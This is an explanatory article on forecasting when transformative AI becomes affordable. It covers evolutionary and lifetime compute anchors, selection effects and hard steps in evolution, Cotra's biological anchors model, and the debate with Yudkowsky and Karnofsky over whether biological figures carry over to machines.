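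Erdil converted energy into computation at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and of the whole body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The closeness of these results to Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because any value for the brain's efficiency already depends on an estimate of its FLOP/s. The result also depends heavily on how much sunlight is counted. All the sunlight reaching Earth over a billion years would be enough to erase about 10⁵⁴ bits at the Landauer limit.

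### The missing world and the wasted selection

These totals count only the computation in animals' brains. Anyone replaying evolution on a computer would also have to simulate bodies for the brains to control and surroundings in which some animals did better than others. Sempere objects that this could raise the computation required above Cotra's figure. Jennifer Lin, whose review of Cotra's report Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, adds that a replay would also need a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored.

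A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* tried to show that the extra computation for a simulated world is manageable. Suppose that world may use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than half of what the neurons use. The earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-metre square gets nearly 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card delivers. That may be enough for fairly detailed physics. But each worm's share would be only a few thousand FLOP/s, much too little to give every worm its own detailed surroundings. The commenter thought that a graphics card per worm would add about seven orders of magnitude. A reply raised the problem of objects that move from one square to the next.

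At the extreme, simulating the whole earth down to its molecules might take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, according to one estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt list. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature so closely is the best way to evolve intelligence, and they point to programs, such as theorem provers, that develop in very abstract worlds. The useful number would be the computation needed to simulate the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for a way to estimate it and gave up.

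Other considerations lower the estimate of how much computation would be needed. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In very dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for example by selecting programs based on how well they do on increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

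Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation that would save, but suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁶, which one human brain would perform in ten seconds at Carlsmith's central estimate. Nobody expects finding AI to take so little computation. Because the savings are so uncertain, evolution's total is no use as a point estimate, and Cotra gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. It works better as an upper bound, provided that simulating the world takes little computation and that step 2 of the argument holds.

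### A million planets, one of them with observers

Step 2 infers from a single success that success was not extremely hard. But people could never have observed a failure. Suppose life begins on a million planets. If intelligence is easy to evolve, all million produce observers, and if it is hard, only one does. Someone who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely sends a probe to one of these planets at random and finds observers there. That result is a million times more likely if intelligence is easy to evolve, so the odds become a million to one in favor of easy.

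Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolved on only one planet in a million. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers. Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve.

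Philosophers disagree about how someone should reason in this position. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from a reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. If that class is all evolved observers, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The discovery therefore leaves the odds even.

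The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If every inhabited planet has a similar population, the easy theory has a million times as many observers as the hard one, so self-indication multiplies the odds in its favour by a million. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hard theory stays there under self-sampling, but ends up at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the easy theory under self-indication.

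Shulman motivates self-indication with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. A listener whose phone rings has good reason to bet on tails. But the principle also has consequences that many people can't accept. It requires anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain of it. And in a case where Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the hard theory predicts one success per 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, evidence favouring that theory by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

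Even self-indication doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early and often, few observers would live on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no apparent sign of life elsewhere. Step 2 is still fairly safe for people who accept the principle, but everyone else needs evidence that observers wouldn't inevitably find, however rarely intelligence evolves.

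### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, offers such evidence. Any human observer must have intelligent ancestors, but humans could have existed without octopuses being intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools.

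Crows and ravens, whose line separated from the human one about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from the human one about 100 million years ago, are another case. These cases make it unlikely that evolving crow-like intelligence from the first nervous systems required luck so rare that it would occur on only one planet in a million.

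This inference is sound only if a crow's intelligence is the sort that could grow into a human's. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general reasoner just by building on it. An octopus's brain could likewise be a design that can't be extended to general reasoning.

Eyes evolved many times in separate lineages, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the lineages inherited from a common ancestor. That wormlike ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that took extraordinary luck to evolve and later made large brains possible.

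### Hard steps and the time left on earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the timing of human evolution. Humans appeared about halfway through the sun's life of some 10 billion years. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved in far less time than that, people should find themselves on a much younger earth. He saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star, so it would be an odd coincidence if the two usually took about the same time. The remaining possibility was that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must then do so before the star dies, and probably late in the time available.

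Carter supposed that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* defines as steps that are unlikely to occur in the time available. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* rises in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete all *n* steps within a habitable period *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

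The earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 percent of successful planets would finish as early as the earth did. With seven steps the share is about 21 percent, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and with twenty it is about 1 percent. A large number of hard steps is therefore unlikely. On average, successful planets have *T*/(*n* + 1) of habitable time left after the last step, and the earth's 1.1 billion years fits four steps best.

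Earth's habitable period is uncertain. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite estimates that 1.0 to 1.9 billion years remain. At 1.9 billion, the best-fitting number of hard steps drops to two or three. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) also links a longer future to fewer hard steps, but notes that a single step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

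How long each evolutionary step took tells us almost nothing about how improbable it was. Hanson compares the steps to five locks that a person has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Some are expected to take ten hours and others a hundred, but we hear only from people who opened all five in time. In their reports, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours, and this would be true even of a lock expected to take a million years.

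The model is more informative about the timing of the hard steps, which should be spread fairly evenly through the earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. The evolution from ape to human could therefore have included one improbable change, but not a long run of them.

Later work has not settled whether intelligence is rare. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) treats the usual time for intelligence to evolve as unknown and finds odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. According to Hanson's letter to the review *Inference*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that each major evolutionary transition would normally take longer than the earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

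Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people often take as a sign of improbability but which could have other causes. The success we know of may have prevented later ones by filling the niche or changing the conditions that made it possible. Earlier ones may have died out without leaving a trace.

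Amoebae of the genus *Paulinella* show how easily a repeated evolutionary step could go unnoticed. Biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured bacterium into a part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and only three of its photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them.

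Mills and colleagues propose that humans evolved fairly quickly once conditions on the planet allowed it, for instance once the air held enough oxygen, rather than through a series of hard steps. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, accepts that each transition might have happened as they describe. He objects that they don't explain why the gaps between the transitions are similar to one another and to the time the earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. He also thinks that an apparently empty universe requires a very improbable step somewhere.

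The spacing of the five candidate hard steps supports Hanson's argument, but perhaps only weakly. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of two or three. Hanson and others had already proposed using even spacing to identify hard steps, so a list that reflects their work may make history look more regular than it was. Whether the sky is empty is also disputed, since many of the scientists who search for alien signals say they have barely begun to look.

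### Where the luck could still be

We can't use the evidence from timing or from clever animals to test what happened before the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses. Life, complex cells and multicellular bodies may each have required enormous luck, but this hardly matters for AI because engineers don't have to repeat those steps. The nervous system is a greater concern. Shulman and Bostrom take it to have evolved only once, and the evolution of early neurons may have involved a design problem that no engineer has noticed.

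The other gap is between animals like crows or chimpanzees and humans. No other species has reached human-level intelligence. The last step may have been hard, or the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche and outlived every other species in their group, including the Neanderthals.

If evolution was lucky in a step that engineers must repeat, the computation it used on Earth is not an upper bound on what they would need. If only one planet in a million succeeds, a replay needs about a million attempts on average, which raises Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt give the same factor, six orders of magnitude, as the top of the range for Erdil's correction for selection effects. The million is an illustration, and the timing evidence doesn't rule out a far larger factor.

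The correction applies only to a blind replay of evolution. Shulman points out that researchers can dissect animal nervous systems, so if the neuron evolved by luck, they can study it instead of waiting for it to evolve again. To copy it, they would still need to understand which of its features matter.

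## The biological anchors model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used estimates for brains and evolution to forecast when a developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. She defined this as a single AI model whose many copies would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For a model trained in 2020, she took that much change to mean a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. She circulated the report as a draft for comment, and Open Philanthropy did not adopt it as an official view.

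The forecast works like an algorithm with four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The result is a probability distribution, because nobody knows the true number.
2. Lower the whole distribution each year, as researchers find algorithms that get the same result with less compute.
3. Project how much compute the biggest spender could buy for one training run, from the price of computing and the willingness to pay for it.
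4. For each year, read off the probability that the affordable amount is larger than the required amount.

The forecast for a given year is 50 percent if half of the lowered distribution falls below the amount of compute a developer could afford that year. Only the first step relies on biology. For that step, Cotra used six biological anchors with medians ranging from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### The lifetime anchor

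The simplest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra took Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's speed and assumed that people reach their peak productivity at about 32, or a billion seconds after birth:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Both numbers come from biology. Their product, 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considers slightly optimistic for 2020, 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost $10 million.

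Cotra did not believe that a median of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, so she multiplied it by 1,000, raising it to 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of her reason was that artificial networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of more than 10,000 such lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn from nothing. Paul Christiano also found that human technologies typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Cotra admits that her factor of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

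Cotra then corrected the distributions on economic grounds. If 10²³ FLOP could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, since AlphaStar cost only about $1 million. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she made smaller reductions as the requirement rose, because fewer companies could have afforded to test those amounts of compute. The correction removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's distribution and hardly changed the others.

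### From the brain's speed to a training run

Three of the anchors, which together carry 65 percent of the weight, use the brain's speed instead of a biological total. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* repeats her report's definition of a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second, however fast the computer runs.

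The rest of the calculation belongs to machine learning:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is how much experience the model must process before it learns whether it did well, so it sets the length of one data point. Cotra's central scaling law, based on machine-learning theory and experiments, is that a model with *P* parameters needs 1,700 × *P*^0.8 data points. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

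Cotra also had to estimate the model's parameter count from its computation per second. In common types of network, each parameter is involved in 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs. She guessed that a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second, partly because people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settled on roughly 30.

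With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium range, the numbers work out as follows:

- **Parameters:** 10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain.
- **Data points:** 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about two per parameter.
- **Experience:** 6.5 × 10¹⁴ × 32,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, more than 600 billion years.
- **Training compute:** 2 × 10¹⁹ × 10¹⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

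Cotra's published median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of that. She combined whole distributions, some of them skewed, so the median need not equal the product of their central values. Both figures were far out of reach in 2020. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, estimates that a run like this would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

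The brain's speed affects the training requirement in two ways. A faster model uses more computation for each second of experience, and because Cotra ties parameters to speed, it also has more parameters and needs more data. Raising the speed tenfold therefore raises the training requirement about 63-fold. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain's speed covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven in the training requirement, even without the uncertainty about data or horizons.

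### Seconds, hours or years

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and splits the range into three anchors that differ only in horizon length. The short anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium anchor 1,000 seconds to about 12 days, and the long anchor 12 days to 32 years. Because each range is a thousand times as long as the one before, moving up one anchor multiplies the training compute required by roughly a thousand.

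The argument for short horizons is that much valuable work comes in small pieces. A customer-service model can learn from recorded calls, where the right reply usually depends on the last few sentences. Most of what it must learn is ordinary English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every word. In 2020 companies were already selling programs that predict what a programmer will type next. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation needed to train even a transformative model.

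Her case for long horizons rests on evolution. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, since it would be doing new jobs or new science. Ordinary training methods were much less efficient and had not improved dramatically in decades, so she expected developers to need meta-learning, in which training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Natural selection seems to have produced animals' ability to learn in a similar way, selecting over whole generations that typically lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two learners is better, each data point might have to last a year.

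Cotra also gives reasons why evolution's timescale might be misleading. A teacher can praise good behaviour long before its benefits appear, as parents do when a child brushes its teeth. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and then string them together. It might also learn a rule from short problems that works on long ones, as someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length. In Karnofsky's example, a model could write an essay by repeatedly adding a good next sentence, without ever training on whole essays. He reports that the reviewers of Cotra's draft found her treatment of this question the most contentious part, and that some thought it too pessimistic.

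Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20 percent. No biological measurement shows which share is closer to the truth.

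### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but bases the number of parameters on human DNA. Each of the genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs can take four values and so holds two bits, for a total of 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Cotra assumed one parameter per byte, the same scaling law, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Her median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes containing instructions for growing a large brain, rather than through all possible large brains, and engineers might be able to do the same.

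Such a design would differ greatly from the networks of 2020. It would perform more than 10 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with about 30 in the neural-network anchors. Cotra doubted that researchers could find one quickly. She also pointed to a cheaper experiment that should have worked if the genome anchor were right. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and she guessed that a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Training it on one hour-long data point per byte of the genome would have cost between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build such quick learners. Her ordinary scaling law put the cost of training the same network at about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had one. She still gave the genome anchor some weight because it might indicate how much of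 a normal network's training has to involve long horizons.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra used the 10⁴¹ FLOP that she estimated for all nervous systems since the first neurons. She expected engineers to avoid some of evolution's waste, but she kept the median at this figure, partly to allow for things she might have undercounted, such as whatever came before true neurons. She also gave the distribution a long tail towards lower amounts.

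| Anchor | Taken from biology | Taken from machine learning or judgement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's speed, years to maturity | Factor of 1,000, correction for what companies had already tried | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed | Factor of 10, parameter ratio, scaling law, horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome size, generation length | Factor of 10, scaling law | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
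| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed | Factor of 10, parameter ratio, scaling law, horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, generation length | Factor of 10, parameter ratio, scaling law | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems | Spread around the median | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | Higher | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own probabilities, and she says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She started with the long-horizon anchor as a naive default and put the chance that this much compute or less would be enough at 80 percent, though she could see how someone might say one in three. She then divided the 80 percent among the long-horizon anchor and the anchors that require less compute. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, so anyone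 who copies its weights will get a slightly later forecast.

Cotra gave the last row only 10 percent because machine learning had already beaten evolution by a wide margin on some tasks. AlphaStar's training run took less compute than animals' nervous systems together perform in one second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. This is a good argument against needing more compute than evolution used for the tasks that networks had learned by 2020, but Cotra acknowledges that those tasks did not yet include learning new skills quickly.

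### Waiting for the price to fall

The other three steps involve no biology. For algorithmic progress, Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total improvement at between one and five orders of magnitude.

She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how the price might fall over the first 20 years. More efficient transistors would make computing about three times cheaper, and chips designed for AI would make it six times cheaper again. Slower progress would then let manufacturers spread their costs over longer production runs, which would halve the price three more times. Together these changes would make computing about 144 times cheaper, equivalent to halving the price about every 2.8 years.

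Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that this cost would then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. That is a larger share than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which she put at about half a percent of GDP for four years, but she thought AI would be worth more.

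A simplified version of the calculation shows how the curves meet. It uses only the medium-horizon median, keeps every rate constant, and halves the requirement every three years. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the American economy grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁴ |
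| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

The affordable amount of compute overtakes the requirement in about 2046. Using the short-horizon median instead lowers the requirement by a factor of 3,000 but moves the date only about ten years earlier. As long as affordable compute keeps growing exponentially, large disagreements about the requirement lead to fairly small disagreements about the date. Once spending reaches its ceiling and prices stop falling, another tenfold increase in compute can take decades to become affordable, or may never do so.

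### The forecast and its weak inputs

The combined distributions give a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Nearly half of the remaining 22 percent comes from the last row of the table of anchors, because she assumed that nobody will build transformative AI this century if even evolution's compute is not enough.

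These are probabilities that someone could afford a particular kind of training run. Cotra left out the possibility that regulation or a shortage of data or suitable training environments would hold developers back, so she thought the probabilities would be too high for the first few years. She expected them to be too low more than 50 years out, since by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Karnofsky thinks the forecast is more likely to be too late than too early, mainly because ingenuity could make such a brute-force run unnecessary.

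Cotra also said she had spent most of her time on the distribution for 2020, the part that rests on biology. She says her forecast of computing prices is probably the least robust piece, especially after 2040. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had given it less thought than any other main component.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. The best of the later networks needed 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been able to aim directly at a narrow, well-defined image test, which nobody can do for a transformative task. Her reasoning was sensible,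 but the adjustment was a guess, and she expected many readers to change it. Over 30 years, halving every three years reduces a requirement about a thousandfold, while halving every 16 months would reduce it about six-millionfold if nothing capped the improvement. The choice between the two rates matters more than the difference between the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors.

The inputs for price and spending can move the date just as far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with very good records of predicting events. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model and left her biological anchors unchanged. The superforecasters' answers implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, and that spending on the largest run would double only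 every 8.4 years. These inputs moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters did not accept the model, however. Their own probability of transformative AI by 2070 was below 4 percent, while the model produced about 35 percent with their inputs.

### A bound without biology

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a different way to carry out the first step. It bounds the training requirement by estimating how much compute a language model would need before nobody could tell its work from a person's.

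A language model predicts the next token of a text, and its error can't fall below a certain floor because human writing is partly unpredictable. The further its error is above that floor, the faster a perfect judge could tell the model's text from human text. Suppose, for illustration, that each token multiplies the judge's odds of being right by 1.01 on average. The judge would then need about 460 tokens, roughly a page, to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the judge to need a whole scientific paper of 10,000 tokens to reach the same odds, each token could multiply them by no more than about 1.0005. A scaling law gives the compute at which the model's error should fall that low. Human judges would need more text than a perfect judge, so the method also allows for the difference.

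If a model can write papers that experts can't distinguish from those of working scientists, it can presumably do much of what scientists do. The resulting figure is an upper bound, since a model could be very useful in research long before it imitated researchers so closely. The calculation doesn't depend on estimates of how fast a brain computes or how many worms live in the soil. It does assume that a scaling law holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it, and that a model that can write a convincing paper can also do the research behind it. The forecaster must also decide how long a text the model has to produce, a judgement much like Cotra's about horizon length.

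## Arguments over whether biological quantities carry over to machines

Cotra's model derives a training requirement from a fact about brains, so it needs some reason to expect brains and machines to use computation in similar ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the late 1990s, denies that there is such a reason in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay consists of imaginary conversations with Hans Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Each bases an argument on a biological number, and Yudkowsky gives all three much the same answer. He also wrote their lines, so the essay is an unreliable guide to what they would have said. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, and several researchers later replied in their own words.

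### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems will use computation as differently as they use energy. Neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes and chips use it to switch transistors, so there is no reason for the totals to match. Nobody concludes from the brain's 20 watts that AI will need 20 watts too, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. In his view, the difference in computation is harder to see only because nobody knows how computation in a brain produces thought, or how the first human-level AI will work.

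Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could manage with less computation than a brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises in half a second takes no more than about a hundred sequential steps, with billions of cells working in parallel. A computer that performs 1,000 steps one after another can imitate 1,000 parallel steps, but the reverse is not generally possible. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations should therefore take a chip far fewer. Yudkowsky also argues that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks practical computers and brains face the same physical limits and that the brain is already close to them. The argument about sequential steps does not depend on which of them is right about energy efficiency.

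Karnofsky replied that he would take watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and was approaching the brain's consumption just as it began to succeed at tasks like vision and speech. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions. This answers part of the objection, but scaling laws don't show how much computation human-level ability requires. They fit equally well whether it takes a hundred times the brain's computation or a hundredth of it.

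### Methods nobody has invented yet

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the other two. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum.

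Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky tests a similar rate against the past. It implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient from 2006 to 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 nobody could get good results from networks with many layers. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 models. Its makers had no standard way to get better results by putting that computation into one large network.

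In chess, whether hardware or software matters more depends on what one measures. Paul Christiano, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, considered Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern chess software could have won that event with about a fiftieth of the computation, and modern hardware could have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware seems to matter more. But the old programs could hardly have reached the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, so software matters far more when the measure is the level of play a program can reach.

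The biological anchors model has a serious problem with its evidence on algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source measured how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an old result, but her forecast is about a level that no existing method had reached. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, asked what it means to say how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to reach that level, since they might stop improving long before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, thought that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough and reported that Cotra put the chance at 50 percent. Both estimates are judgements, and no experiment near that scale supports them.

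Karnofsky's main reply is that the forecast doesn't require AI to be built in the way Cotra describes. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that she "acts as if" developers will use brute-force trial and error, and says they almost certainly won't. He expects narrow systems to earn money, attract data and funding, and take on broader work until some combination of them can automate enough of science. There may never be a single decisive training run. He uses the calculation to estimate when such a run would become affordable, because he thinks AI is unlikely to take much longer than that. In his direct reply to Yudkowsky, he also pointed out that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had led the field for nearly a decade, and said he wouldn't confidently bet on something else replacing it by 2040.

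### Does the estimate err late?

Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the amount of computation needed to build a mind by the most efficient known method should keep falling. In Yudkowsky's account, a person on the internet in 2006 calculates that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations and assumes that AI will need as many. Developers later adopted gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in training. Yudkowsky estimates that this reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. He claims he could have predicted that researchers would find something better than replaying evolution, but not that he could have named the method. By the same reasoning, if a brute-force method becomes feasible in 2050, one that needs less computation should work sooner.

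Cotra accepts much of this. She wrote that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, someone will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one. She still treated her dates as rough central estimates, because the obstacles she had left out could delay AI.

Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's forecast is too late also conflicts with another of his beliefs. He suspected in 2021 that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, the methods of 2020 might never reach human level on the compute Cotra allows, and her requirement could be too low instead of too high. The imaginary Open Philanthropy raises this point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and Yudkowsky admits it has some merit. He then separates two claims, that the biological estimate reveals very little about when AI will arrive and that his own understanding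 of AI suggests 2050 is too late. Nothing about brains supports the second claim, so readers have to judge it on whatever other evidence he offers.

For people who insist on using biology, he suggests a range from the total computation of evolution down to that of a single brain. As researchers learn more, the method that needs the least computation moves from the evolutionary end of the range towards the brain. He says this shows only a direction and provides no useful dates.

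### How informative is a very loose ceiling?

Karnofsky's bounds are probabilities that transformative AI will exist by certain years:

| Year | His probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are wide and rely on judgement as well as the anchors. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He normally takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowers the figure to 50 percent here because he thinks anyone predicting something so extraordinary carries a burden of proof.

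How much anyone learns from a ceiling depends on what they believed before. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over every order of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10⁶⁵ FLOP, then accepts evolution's 10⁴¹ as a firm ceiling, rules out 24 of the 40 orders of magnitude, or 60 percent of their probability. Someone who had already settled on 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ learns nothing. This explains much of the dispute. Karnofsky had in mind readers who assume that AI is far off, and he told Yudkowsky that people who expect AI soon on other grounds have no reason to change their minds because of the anchors.

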